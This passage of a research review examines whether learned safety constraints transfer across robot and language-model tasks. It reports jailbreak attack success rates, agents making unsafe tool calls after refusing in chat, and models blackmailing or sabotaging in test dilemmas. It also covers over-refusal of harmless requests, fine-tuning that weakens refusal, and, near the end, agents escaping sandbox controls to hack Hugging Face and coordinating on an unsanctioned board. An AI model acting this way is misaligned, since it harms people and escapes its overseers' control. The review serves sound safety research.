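In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold while the robot works. Their method, ACoFi, compares the critic's rating of an action with an updated rating one step later. If the first rating was too optimistic, the filter becomes stricter. In their two simulated navigation tasks, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold. They suggest that a robot could keep adjusting the threshold across a sequence of tasks that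 share a source of error, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones.

However, both ratings come from the same critic. In Cao and Bansal's slippery region, the critic had learned from the mistaken world model and its two ratings matched, so ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps. The threshold did not adapt, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent that the world model predicted with the one inferred from the next camera image. They then rate the proposed action by the worst latent within a distance $\rho$ of the new prediction $\hat z$:

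$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z-\hat z\| \le \rho} V(z).$$

$V$ is the ordinary safety estimate, and $\rho$ grows when recent predictions have been wrong. On a wet floor, for example, a robot could tap its brakes, detect that it slows less than expected, and stay further from the door. On a dry floor, its predictions would be accurate and $\rho$ would stay small. The car using this method steered away from the obstacle.

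In the vase task with altered timing or delayed images, the method had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi. A later test replayed recorded action sequences in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received old camera images, the method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing method. It needs about 40 milliseconds of computation per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other methods. More of its simulated runs also went unfinished, because the task policy had not learned how to resume after an intervention.

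Both methods use an update that explains what their guarantees cover. After each step, the tolerated error rate $\alpha_t$ changes according to

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the actual error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With Cao and Bansal's settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, one such miss lowers the tolerated rate by 0.04, and one accurate step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. This is a long-run average, and over short tasks the guarantee is weaker. For a 50-step task with their simulation settings, Cao and Bansal's bound allows misses on up to 64% of steps. A miss need not cause an accident, but the method also has to observe an error before it can react, which is too late if the first error is the collision.

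### Asking for help and relearning

A robot that is unsure could also ask a person for help. To decide when to ask, Kenton and colleagues tested a warning score that combined the average and spread of value estimates from five CoinRun agents. After training on 10 levels, including the spread improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead or after training on more levels. In this game, a warning one step before the lava often comes too late because the agent is already in the air.

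False alarms also take up people's time. Suppose 1% of steps are dangerous, and the warning sounds on 90% of these and on 10% of safe steps. A 50-step chore then produces about five false alarms, and only a little over one chore in three produces at least one justified alarm.

Relearning the constraint corrects the source of the error if the target task supplies the necessary labels. Fine-tuning largely achieved this when Mani and colleagues moved a safety model to a task with different hazards. But the agent may have to violate the new constraint to learn it. A spurious hazard is hard to unlearn because the agent avoids it. If the robot never enters the garden, it gets no evidence that the garden is safe, so someone has to demonstrate this or let the robot explore.

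### Comparisons that reveal the harm

Negative transfer occurs when an agent performs worse or less safely by using what it learned earlier than by learning from scratch. An average over several target tasks can hide this. Suppose a robot that learns from scratch breaks 0.3 plates per evening in each of ten kitchens. With a transferred constraint, it breaks 0.1 in nine of them and 1.5 in the tenth, which has wet floors. The average falls to 0.24, although the robot breaks five times as many plates in the tenth kitchen.

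Transferred constraints have done harm in experiments. The shared filter in *CrossSafe* made one robot arm less safe. Under the hardest dynamics, some of Zubia and colleagues' guided student agents started out worse than agents learning from scratch. Both methods still helped on average.

Researchers can detect such harm by comparing two agents on the same target task, one with the transferred constraint and one without it. Both agents need the same amount of experience, starting conditions and random seed, and researchers should report the result for every pair as well as the average. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) counts harmful cases in this way, although it measures the value of the final policy, not safety violations. When its agents used data from all source tasks, 8 to 21 of 30 runs were materially worse than training on the target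 task alone, depending on the amount of target data. A method that selected what to transfer reduced this to between 0 and 8 runs. At a sample size where none of that method's runs was materially worse, 5 of the 30 were still slightly worse.

For a safety constraint, each pair needs separate figures for violations and completed tasks. Adding a third agent that is given the true constraint shows how much of the lost performance was unnecessary. Mootz and colleagues included such a comparison, using a filter that read the block's position directly from the simulator. With this filter, the planner reached 74% of the goals, and 3% of episodes ended in a collision. With the general latent, it reached only 39%, so it was mostly stopping when there was no danger.

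## Have these methods been applied to language models and robot foundation models?

In most experiments so far, researchers trained small networks in simulators. They have also put explicit cost limits on language models and on robot foundation models, which are large networks that follow instructions across many tasks. The limits greatly reduced harmful behaviour, and much of the improvement carried over to new prompts, attacks and scenes. But few tests involved a new kind of harm, and very little work of this type seems to exist on language-model agents that use tools.

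### Safe RLHF

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. A single score has to reflect both how helpful and how harmful a response is.

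In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$, and the harmlessness rankings and labels train a cost model $C$. For a pair in which $y_w$ is more harmful than $y_l$, the cost model minimises

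$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Rankings alone would not determine where to put the limit, because the responses in a pair may both be safe or both be harmful.

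Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Because this is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0.$$

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, which the designer can make stricter by raising $d$. Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can cancel out the positive costs of harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets the limit for any $d$ up to 0.8. Müller and colleagues criticised the same kind of cancellation between episodes.

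Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also attacked the model themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Human evaluators and GPT-4 also rated the final model more helpful.

An adjustable multiplier worked better than a fixed penalty here too. The researchers trained versions of the model, each with one of seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

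### Does the cost model work for new harms?

The test prompts included some written for the 14 harm categories, some from public datasets and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. The prompts were new, but the cost model had learned from labels covering the same 14 categories. The test therefore shows that the trained chatbot can handle new examples of familiar harms. Researchers could test transfer to a new harm by leaving a category out of the cost model's training data and measuring harmful responses in that category.

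The cost model correctly classified 96% of responses as safe or harmful in the first round, but 85% and 86% in the next two. The drop may be because the prompts from successful attacks were harder to judge. Each round had its own data and cost model, so these figures do not show how well the first model would have judged the later prompts.

Much of the later work changes how training uses the cost model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several such methods. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The method introduced in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* instead leaves the language model frozen and balances reward against cost while the model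 generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the original approach to models that also take images as input.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to transferring a constraint. It uses a cost model released by Dai and colleagues to train a language model with a new algorithm, which finds its own multiplier. This kind of transfer worked best when the reward changed in the gridworlds. However, the experiment tests whether the algorithm converges, not whether the cost model recognises unfamiliar harms.

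If a cost model gives a new kind of harm a low score, the language model can stay within its cost limit while producing that harm. An evaluation that uses the same cost model would not detect it. The human labels in the original study avoid this problem, but published tests that hold out a whole category of harm appear to be rare.

### A safe region inside the model

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces SaP (safety polytope), a method that corrects a language model's internal state as it generates text, without changing its weights. SaP learns a region of safe states from the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word).

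The idea comes from CoCoRL, which Krause co-authored. Like CoCoRL's convex hull of safe demonstrations, SaP's safe region has flat boundaries:

$$\phi_k^\top f \le \xi_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Here $f$ is a list of features that a small additional network, the concept encoder, computes from the activations. Each $\phi_k$ gives the direction of one boundary, called a facet, and $\xi_k$ gives its limit.

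If an activation falls outside the region, the algorithm searches for the smallest change that brings it back inside. Suppose one feature measures violence and another deception, with a limit of 3 on violence and 5 on their sum. An activation with values 4 and 2 breaks both limits. If the algorithm could edit these features directly, it would lower violence to 3, which satisfies both limits. In practice, it takes 100 small steps that penalise violations, so it finds only an approximate solution.

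CoCoRL's safety guarantee does not apply to SaP, because the midpoint between two safe activations might not produce a safe response, whereas a mixture of two safe policies is safe on average. Chen and colleagues instead rely on evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions in their activations.

SaP also learns its boundaries differently from CoCoRL. Computing a convex hull is impractical with thousands of dimensions, so SaP trains a classifier on examples labelled safe and unsafe. It therefore needs unsafe examples, which CoCoRL does not, and has to place its boundaries somewhere between the two groups.

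### New attacks

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three language models against nine attacks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. For each model, they trained the polytope on the three most successful attacks other than Adaptive Attack. The table shows success rates for the attacks left out of training. The three training attacks were identified from the published success rates.

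| Model | Five other attacks, no defence | Five other attacks, SaP | Adaptive Attack, no defence | Adaptive Attack, SaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.7% | 0% | 60% | 2% |
| Ministral-8B | 41.0% | 1.7% | 100% | 14% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |

The results for Ministral are strong evidence that the constraint can transfer to new attacks. The five other attacks hardly worked on Llama2 even without a defence, so Adaptive Attack is the more informative test for that model. SaP gave Qwen2 no protection against Adaptive Attack.

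A classifier can recognise harmful text accurately and still be poor at correcting a model's activations. An ordinary neural network classified 97% of Llama2's test examples correctly, compared with 91% for the polytope. But when the researchers used the network to correct Llama2's activations, an attack called GCG still succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they used the polytope.

SaP barely changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but another experiment suggests that Ministral's polytope marks many harmless states as unsafe. When the researchers made Ministral say "Sorry" whenever it left the safe region, its MMLU score fell from 63% to 29%, close to guessing. This may be partly because the training data label every token of a harmful response as unsafe, including harmless tokens. Small corrections can hide such errors because the model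 may still answer correctly. Under many attacks, SaP also made Ministral produce incoherent text, which may prevent harm but does not help the user.

### Does the polytope cover new harms?

A new attack is often another way to phrase or disguise a familiar harmful request. To study different kinds of harm, Chen and colleagues trained a polytope on BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories, using only safe or unsafe labels. Some facets still became specialised. In one test on text about child abuse, one facet responded most strongly to bullying and another to kidnapping.

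This suggests that the method can separate several harms without category labels. But the training data included examples from every category, so the experiment does not test whether an existing facet would detect a harm missing from the data.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examines whether flat boundaries are the best choice. Its learned boundaries converged to two planes, which it interprets as suggestive evidence that a few linear constraints are enough for the safety classification task it studied. This supports the polytope's shape, but its boundaries could still be in the wrong place for a new harm.

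### SafeVLA

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and chooses a robot's actions. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one in simulated homes under explicit cost limits. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one, which combines both tasks.

Each violation added 1 to the cost. The five types of violation included repeated collisions in a tight corner, damage to fragile objects near the target, and contact with dangerous equipment. For each task, the cost limit was 20% of the cost reached by a robot trained only for task reward. A Lagrange multiplier enforced this limit.

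| Task | Success, reward only | Success, fixed penalty | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, reward only | Cost, fixed penalty | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82% | 75% | 87% | 12.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91% | 92% | 93% | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 61% | 45% | 64% | 43.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total cost across the three tasks was 84% lower than with training for reward alone, and its success rate was slightly higher on each task. The fixed penalty gave worse results on every task.

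The variety of the training scenes mattered. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method in one-room scenes without the deliberately difficult features, the safety cost on the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and the success rate fell from 87% to 65%. Kim and colleagues likewise found that inferring a constraint required varied demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the designers had specified the constraint correctly, but the robot still needed varied scenes to learn to obey it.

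### Unfamiliar scenes and instructions

Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeVLA with different colours, lighting and materials, and describe its safety costs as generally contained and highly stable. Most of its safe behaviour did transfer, and its costs stayed far below those of the robot trained only for reward in familiar scenes. However, SafeVLA no longer met the constraint for finding an object. Its costs in all four tests were between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit of about 2.3.

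For fetching, the paper gives the cost in familiar scenes as 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another. The average increase under visual changes is therefore either 3.1 or 2.2.

The robot did better in DivScene, a collection of 81 scene types that differ from the training homes. Its average cost there was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for the robot trained only for reward, and their success rates were similar. This is good evidence of transfer to new places, although the tasks and types of violation were familiar.

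It also handled reworded instructions fairly well. When synonyms replaced familiar words, its success rate at finding objects fell from 87% to 75% and its cost rose from 1.9 to 2.5. For the robot trained only for reward, success fell from 82% to 57% and cost rose from 12 to 41.

In the hardest test, new goals and unfamiliar instructions made success almost impossible. SafeVLA's average safety cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the robot trained only for reward. SafeVLA often explored and then largely stopped moving. Stopping is sensible when the robot cannot follow an instruction, but it does not show that the robot can complete unfamiliar tasks safely.

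### Are the new hazards really new?

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to identify types of unsafe behaviour beyond the original five, including collisions with walls, getting stuck in doorways and knocking objects over. SafeVLA's total cost for these new types was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for the robot trained only for reward.

The original five types already covered between 95% and 100% of the violations in each new category, so training had penalised nearly all of this behaviour under the original types. This weakens their argument that the robot had learned a general safety logic. A better test would use a danger that overlaps little or not at all with those types, such as a wet floor that looks dry.

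Zhang and colleagues ran a trained policy on a physical two-armed robot. The policy avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success or violation rates. The transfer required adjusting the simulator to match the robot and converting the robot's camera images into object positions.

### Stricter limits for robot models

SafeVLA limits average cost. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such limits do not guarantee that any particular run is safe. *VLSA* (2025) also objects that training like SafeVLA's provides no explicit mechanism for enforcing a constraint once the robot is in use, and proposes a separate safety layer that requires no further training of the robot model.

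*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a safety critic to estimate which states the robot can stay safe from. The robot pursues reward in those states and learns to recover when it is near unsafe ones. Another model rates the safety of camera images against written criteria, so people do not have to label every step. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced safety costs by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

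*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model during training to predict how unsafe possible actions would be. This could let a system learn from fewer real accidents, but a world model can miss unfamiliar dangers, as happened with the simulated car that jumped out of a forbidden region.

### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent that sends emails or edits files is closer to the robots than a chatbot is, because its actions change what happens next. Safe RLHF covers only single-turn conversations. No published study appears to have trained a tool-using agent under a CMDP that limits harm and then tested it in held-out environments.

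*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) applies constrained optimisation to language-model agents, but to make their answers reliable at low cost rather than to limit harmful actions.

Other methods use the reward to train agents to be cautious. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) combines several goals, including safe tool use and appropriate refusal, into one score for the agent's whole sequence of actions. It has no separate cost limit, so the balance between caution and task success depends on how the designer combines the scores.

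*Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a model that uses business software. In one type of training example, a simulated customer makes a request that requires a tool the model lacks at that point. The model should explain the problem or ask for more information. If it makes a premature call that changes the system's state, it receives zero reward for that example.

Unlike a fixed penalty, this rule deducts more when the reward is larger. But it does not discourage a model from acting too soon when its expected reward is zero. The rule also defines premature calls only in the training examples, so the model still has to recognise them in new situations.

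Slutzky, Slor and colleagues provide more direct evidence about unseen tasks, although their agent learned by imitation rather than under a cost limit. They fine-tuned two versions of a Llama 3.2 model on customer-management tasks. One copied a teacher that avoided high-risk situations and dealt with risks that arose, while the other copied a teacher that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the one with the safer teacher had considerably more difficulty copying its teacher on new tasks.

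One explanation is that safe behaviour can change more sharply from task to task than behaviour that ignores safety. If a robot can drive over a rug, a small change in the table's position changes its path only a little. If it has to go around the rug, the same change may switch the best route from the left side to the right. Slutzky and colleagues prove, for a simplified control problem in which the agent must withstand disturbances, that in many cases the best controller is more sensitive to changes in the task when it has to be safe.

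Their comparison measures how closely each agent copied its teacher, not how many harmful actions it took. An agent could differ from a safe teacher by being more cautious, or copy the teacher closely but make one small mistake with serious consequences. A comparable test of an agent trained with a separate cost function would need to count harmful actions and completed tasks in environments the agent had never seen.

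## What do the results imply for the caution of language-model agents?

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with simulated access to medical records. A user asked the model to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but did not give the new dose. Before safety training, the model guessed 1,500 milligrams twice a day and entered the order. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose instead. Caution in an agent means refusing, checking, asking or holding back before an action that may be harmful or irreversible.

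The experiments with robots and gridworlds suggest six conditions under which a learned constraint transfers well. The table compares each condition with a language-model agent's situation and marks which comparisons researchers have tested.

| Condition for transfer | Does a language-model agent meet it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The same things count as harm in both tasks | Often, but many harms depend on who gave permission | Inference |
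| Both tasks share a description of states and actions | Yes for requests, less so for actions | Tested |
| The source data cover the target task | Pretraining covers many hazards in text, but few from an agent's side | Partly tested |
| Somebody can recognise a failure | In simulated tasks, but often not in real use | Inference |
| The constraint is separate from the reward | Rarely | Inference from published training methods |
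| Something protects the constraint during later training | Usually not | Tested, with mixed results |

### What language adds

Robots with different bodies need common features before they can share a constraint. Anwar and colleagues, for example, had to relearn the Ant's constraint from its position alone before a robot without legs could use it. Language may give language-model agents a shared way to describe constraints from the start. "Do not delete the only copy of a file" means the same in an email program and a database. Pretraining also exposes a model to accounts of phishing, overdoses and lost backups, so nobody has to demonstrate these dangers. A user can also state a new rule in a sentence, whereas a robot that has never encountered ice has to slip on it or watch somebody avoid it to learn the danger.

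These advantages are mostly inferences, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for them. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

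Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. These conversations involved no tools, and the model did not have to act itself. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than the models trained on dilemmas close to the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step that rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's written principles.

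This may be because an explanation identifies which part of a situation makes an action wrong. Lindner and colleagues had to do this by hand, separating the features that measured danger from those that described the car's goal. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models and tests, and a fictional dilemma about blackmail is much easier to notice than a missing dose.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

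Refusing a request in text is a different action from deciding not to call a tool. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' refusals in chat carry over to their tool calls as agents. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five open models with and without tools. Twenty programmed rules identified unsafe calls, such as one that left out a required approval. The table shows how often a model made an unsafe call for a harmful request that it had refused in chat.

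| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusal, all instructions | With neutral instructions | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Stated rules helped every model, but they nearly closed the gap only for Gemma and Command R. Command R's figures are low partly because it rarely used tools at all. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

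The comparison does not isolate the effect of having tools, because the wording also changed. The requests named particular tools in the tool-enabled version and mentioned none in the chat version. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which made a similar comparison earlier, cites a browser agent built on GPT-4o that pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the prompts, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat.

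Gupta and colleagues also identified a direction in the models' activations associated with refusal. Activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Strengthening it enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless ones or degraded the output. The learned refusal therefore influences actions, but adjusting its strength involves the same trade-off as moving the threshold of a robot's safety filter.

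Most agents in such studies use tools with meaningful names. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that the tools' names and arguments make the meaning of an action explicit. Clicks on a screen are less explicit, because the same click can open a file in one program and delete it in another. Caution would probably transfer less well for agents that work by clicking.

### Unlabelled harm and combined rewards

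A robot's fall is easier to label than an email that reveals private information, because the email looks like any other and whether it does harm may depend on what the recipient was allowed to know. Even an accurate rule against sharing medical records would be wrong for an agent whose job is to send them to the patient's new doctor.

Plaut's experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the result. The scoring model receives a list of possible risks for each task, but the agent does not see this list. Nobody writes such a list for ordinary use, so training on real tasks would probably leave many harms unlabelled. If the agent is also rewarded for finishing a task in a way that causes unlabelled harm, it learns that this way is acceptable.

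Where labels exist, developers often combine them with task success. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, score an agent's whole sequence of actions on the safety of its tool choices, the safety of the arguments it passes to them, the safety of its response, and its helpfulness. The reward is mainly a weighted average,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where each score $r_i$ lies between −1 and 1 and $w_i$ is its weight.

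Suppose a run's overall score is the average of its tool-safety and helpfulness scores. With invented numbers, a cautious run might score 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, averaging 0.5, while a reckless run scores −0.2 and 1, averaging 0.4. In a new task where caution leaves more of the work undone, the cautious run's helpfulness might fall to −0.6 and its average to 0.2, so further training would favour recklessness. This is another form of Yue and colleagues' two-path example. RUBAS can give a penalty score when an agent breaks a strict rule, which makes such a reversal less likely, but the penalty is still averaged with the other scores.

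The danger arises mainly during further training. A finished agent carries its trained behaviour into a new task but not its training objective, and that behaviour may be more cautious than the objective required. No published experiment seems to have tested this by varying the reward for a harmful shortcut.

Safe RLHF and SafeVLA show that large models can learn under a separate cost limit. Another option is to keep the safety check outside the agent, as with a robot's safety filter. *SafeMCP* (2026) did this for a GPT-4o agent and raised the agent's average safety score from 31% to 78% in environments the safety module had not seen.

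### Harmless training that weakens caution

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation or programming, then gave them harmful tasks.

| Model and domain | Harmful tasks completed, before | Harmful tasks completed, after | Harmful tasks refused, before | Harmful tasks refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
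| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 24% | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27% | 54% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14% | 57% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43% | 66% | 15% | 3% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63% | 72% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58% | 86% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50% | 78% | 20% | 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training, but reduced caution explains only part of the increase. Before the training, the web agents completed no more than 6% of harmless tasks, so they probably failed at many harmful ones too. Two of them refused slightly more often afterwards. The Llama web agent completed 35% of the harmful tasks it did not refuse before the training, and 67% afterwards. By a rough calculation, this greater competence accounts for more than half of the increase in harmful tasks it completed. The programming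 results are better evidence of weakened caution, because all five models refused less often, although GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

Training had apparently made refusal less likely without erasing the ability to refuse. When Hahm and colleagues made every response begin with "I can't", the Llama web agent refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%. They then used an automated search to find better opening phrases, which raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68 percentage points and lowered success on harmless ones by only about 2 points. Refusal may therefore be easier to recover than a gait that a robot has forgotten.

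Removing harmful examples from the training data may not be enough to prevent such changes. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on artificial records of tool use. In a test scenario where the model could leak information, it did so 4.6% of the time before this training and about 24% afterwards, whether or not the researchers had filtered out the harmful examples. Training on data that were benign from the start raised the rate to 15.5%.

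Plaut found much less forgetting. He trained four small models on half of the ToolEmu tasks, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested them on the other half. His measure of persistence compares three safety scores:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}.$$

On average, 84% of the gain in safety survived later helpfulness training. For example, a model might score 1.5 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. In the reverse order, only about a tenth or less of the gain in helpfulness survived the later safety training.

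Hahm and colleagues mostly tested whether agents carried out malicious requests, while most of Plaut's tasks were legitimate but risky, like the metformin request. Plaut's two stages of training also used the same tasks, so the second stage may have put little pressure on the model to undo what it learned in the first. His training method discourages large departures from the starting model, much as weight consolidation does, but he points out that this did not prevent a large change in the first stage. He also cannot rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective.

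The persistent caution came with lower helpfulness. Across all of Plaut's training runs, the change in safety accounted for 77% of the variation in the change in helpfulness. Training for both at once did not improve this tradeoff, even though the data included examples of agents that scored well on both by looking up the missing information before they acted.

Whether a language model stays cautious may depend more on what later training rewards than on whether later training happens. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents survived reinforcement learning, but the environments were chosen to reduce harmful behaviour, so the later training supported what the documents had taught.

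OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less favourable result. The researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that made good choices, then on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training. The documents improved the model's answers to closely related questions but, on average, made no significant difference when it acted as an agent. The two companies also used different documents and models, so the contrast does not show that the later rewards caused the weaker result.

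### Tests in unfamiliar environments

Loye and colleagues trained agents to be careful in one set of environments and tested them in another. For training, they used 82 environments with 805 tools and wrote a separate scoring scheme for each task. They then tested three models on four existing safety benchmarks. The average risk score fell from 53% to 16% for Qwen3-8B, from 55% to 25% for Qwen3-14B, and from 37% to 28% for GLM-4.7-Flash. The training environments also came from existing benchmarks and datasets, so the tests may have been more familiar to the agents than they seem.

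One training method compared with RUBAS gave GLM-4.7-Flash an average risk of 7%, far lower than RUBAS did, but it also reduced the model's score on ordinary tool use from 68% to zero.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* trained three models on Agent-SafetyBench, which contains about 2,000 tasks in 349 environments, and tested them on other benchmarks without further training. The table shows the models' average harm score on malicious tasks, the success rate of attacks that inserted instructions into the prompt, and the share of harmless requests the models refused.

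| Model | Harm score, before → after | Successful attacks, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 55% → 42% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 46% → 29% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 19% → 28% | 43% → 19% |

Phi-4 refused many harmless requests before the training and became more useful but less safe afterwards, which counts as negative transfer if one considers only safety. The method teaches a model to write out a safety check before risky actions. Without this check, Qwen2.5-7B refused 59% of malicious tasks, compared with 87% under the full method.

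The training also reduced leaks of private information in a separate test, from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4. This is encouraging evidence of transfer to new tasks. However, the researchers did not hold out any of Agent-SafetyBench's eight risk categories, so the experiment does not test transfer to a new kind of harm.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues found a larger gap between familiar and new tasks when an agent had to copy a teacher's safe behaviour closely. In customer management, the agent's copying error was 57% higher on new tasks than on familiar ones, compared with only 7% higher for an agent whose teacher ignored safety. With a simulated quadcopter, the error at new destinations was almost six times as high when the teacher avoided dangerous regions as when the teacher did not.

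These findings may be compatible with the better benchmark results. An agent can refuse an openly malicious request in the same way in any environment, and RUBAS reduced both Qwen models' harm scores on such requests to zero. Safe customer management requires the agent to know when to warn a user and then continue, and that judgment depends more on the task. Refusal may therefore transfer more easily than checking or asking, although no study has compared them directly.

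### The Hugging Face incident

Agents have also acted outside their authorised scope in real systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The incident shows that such failures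 can do damage outside a simulation, but not what causes them. The models were operating under reduced safeguards, and according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails used in the company's products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The agents may never have learned caution that covered this situation, or their training may have rewarded success on the evaluation more strongly than it discouraged breaking out. Later training could also have weakened caution they had learned earlier.

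### Three predictions

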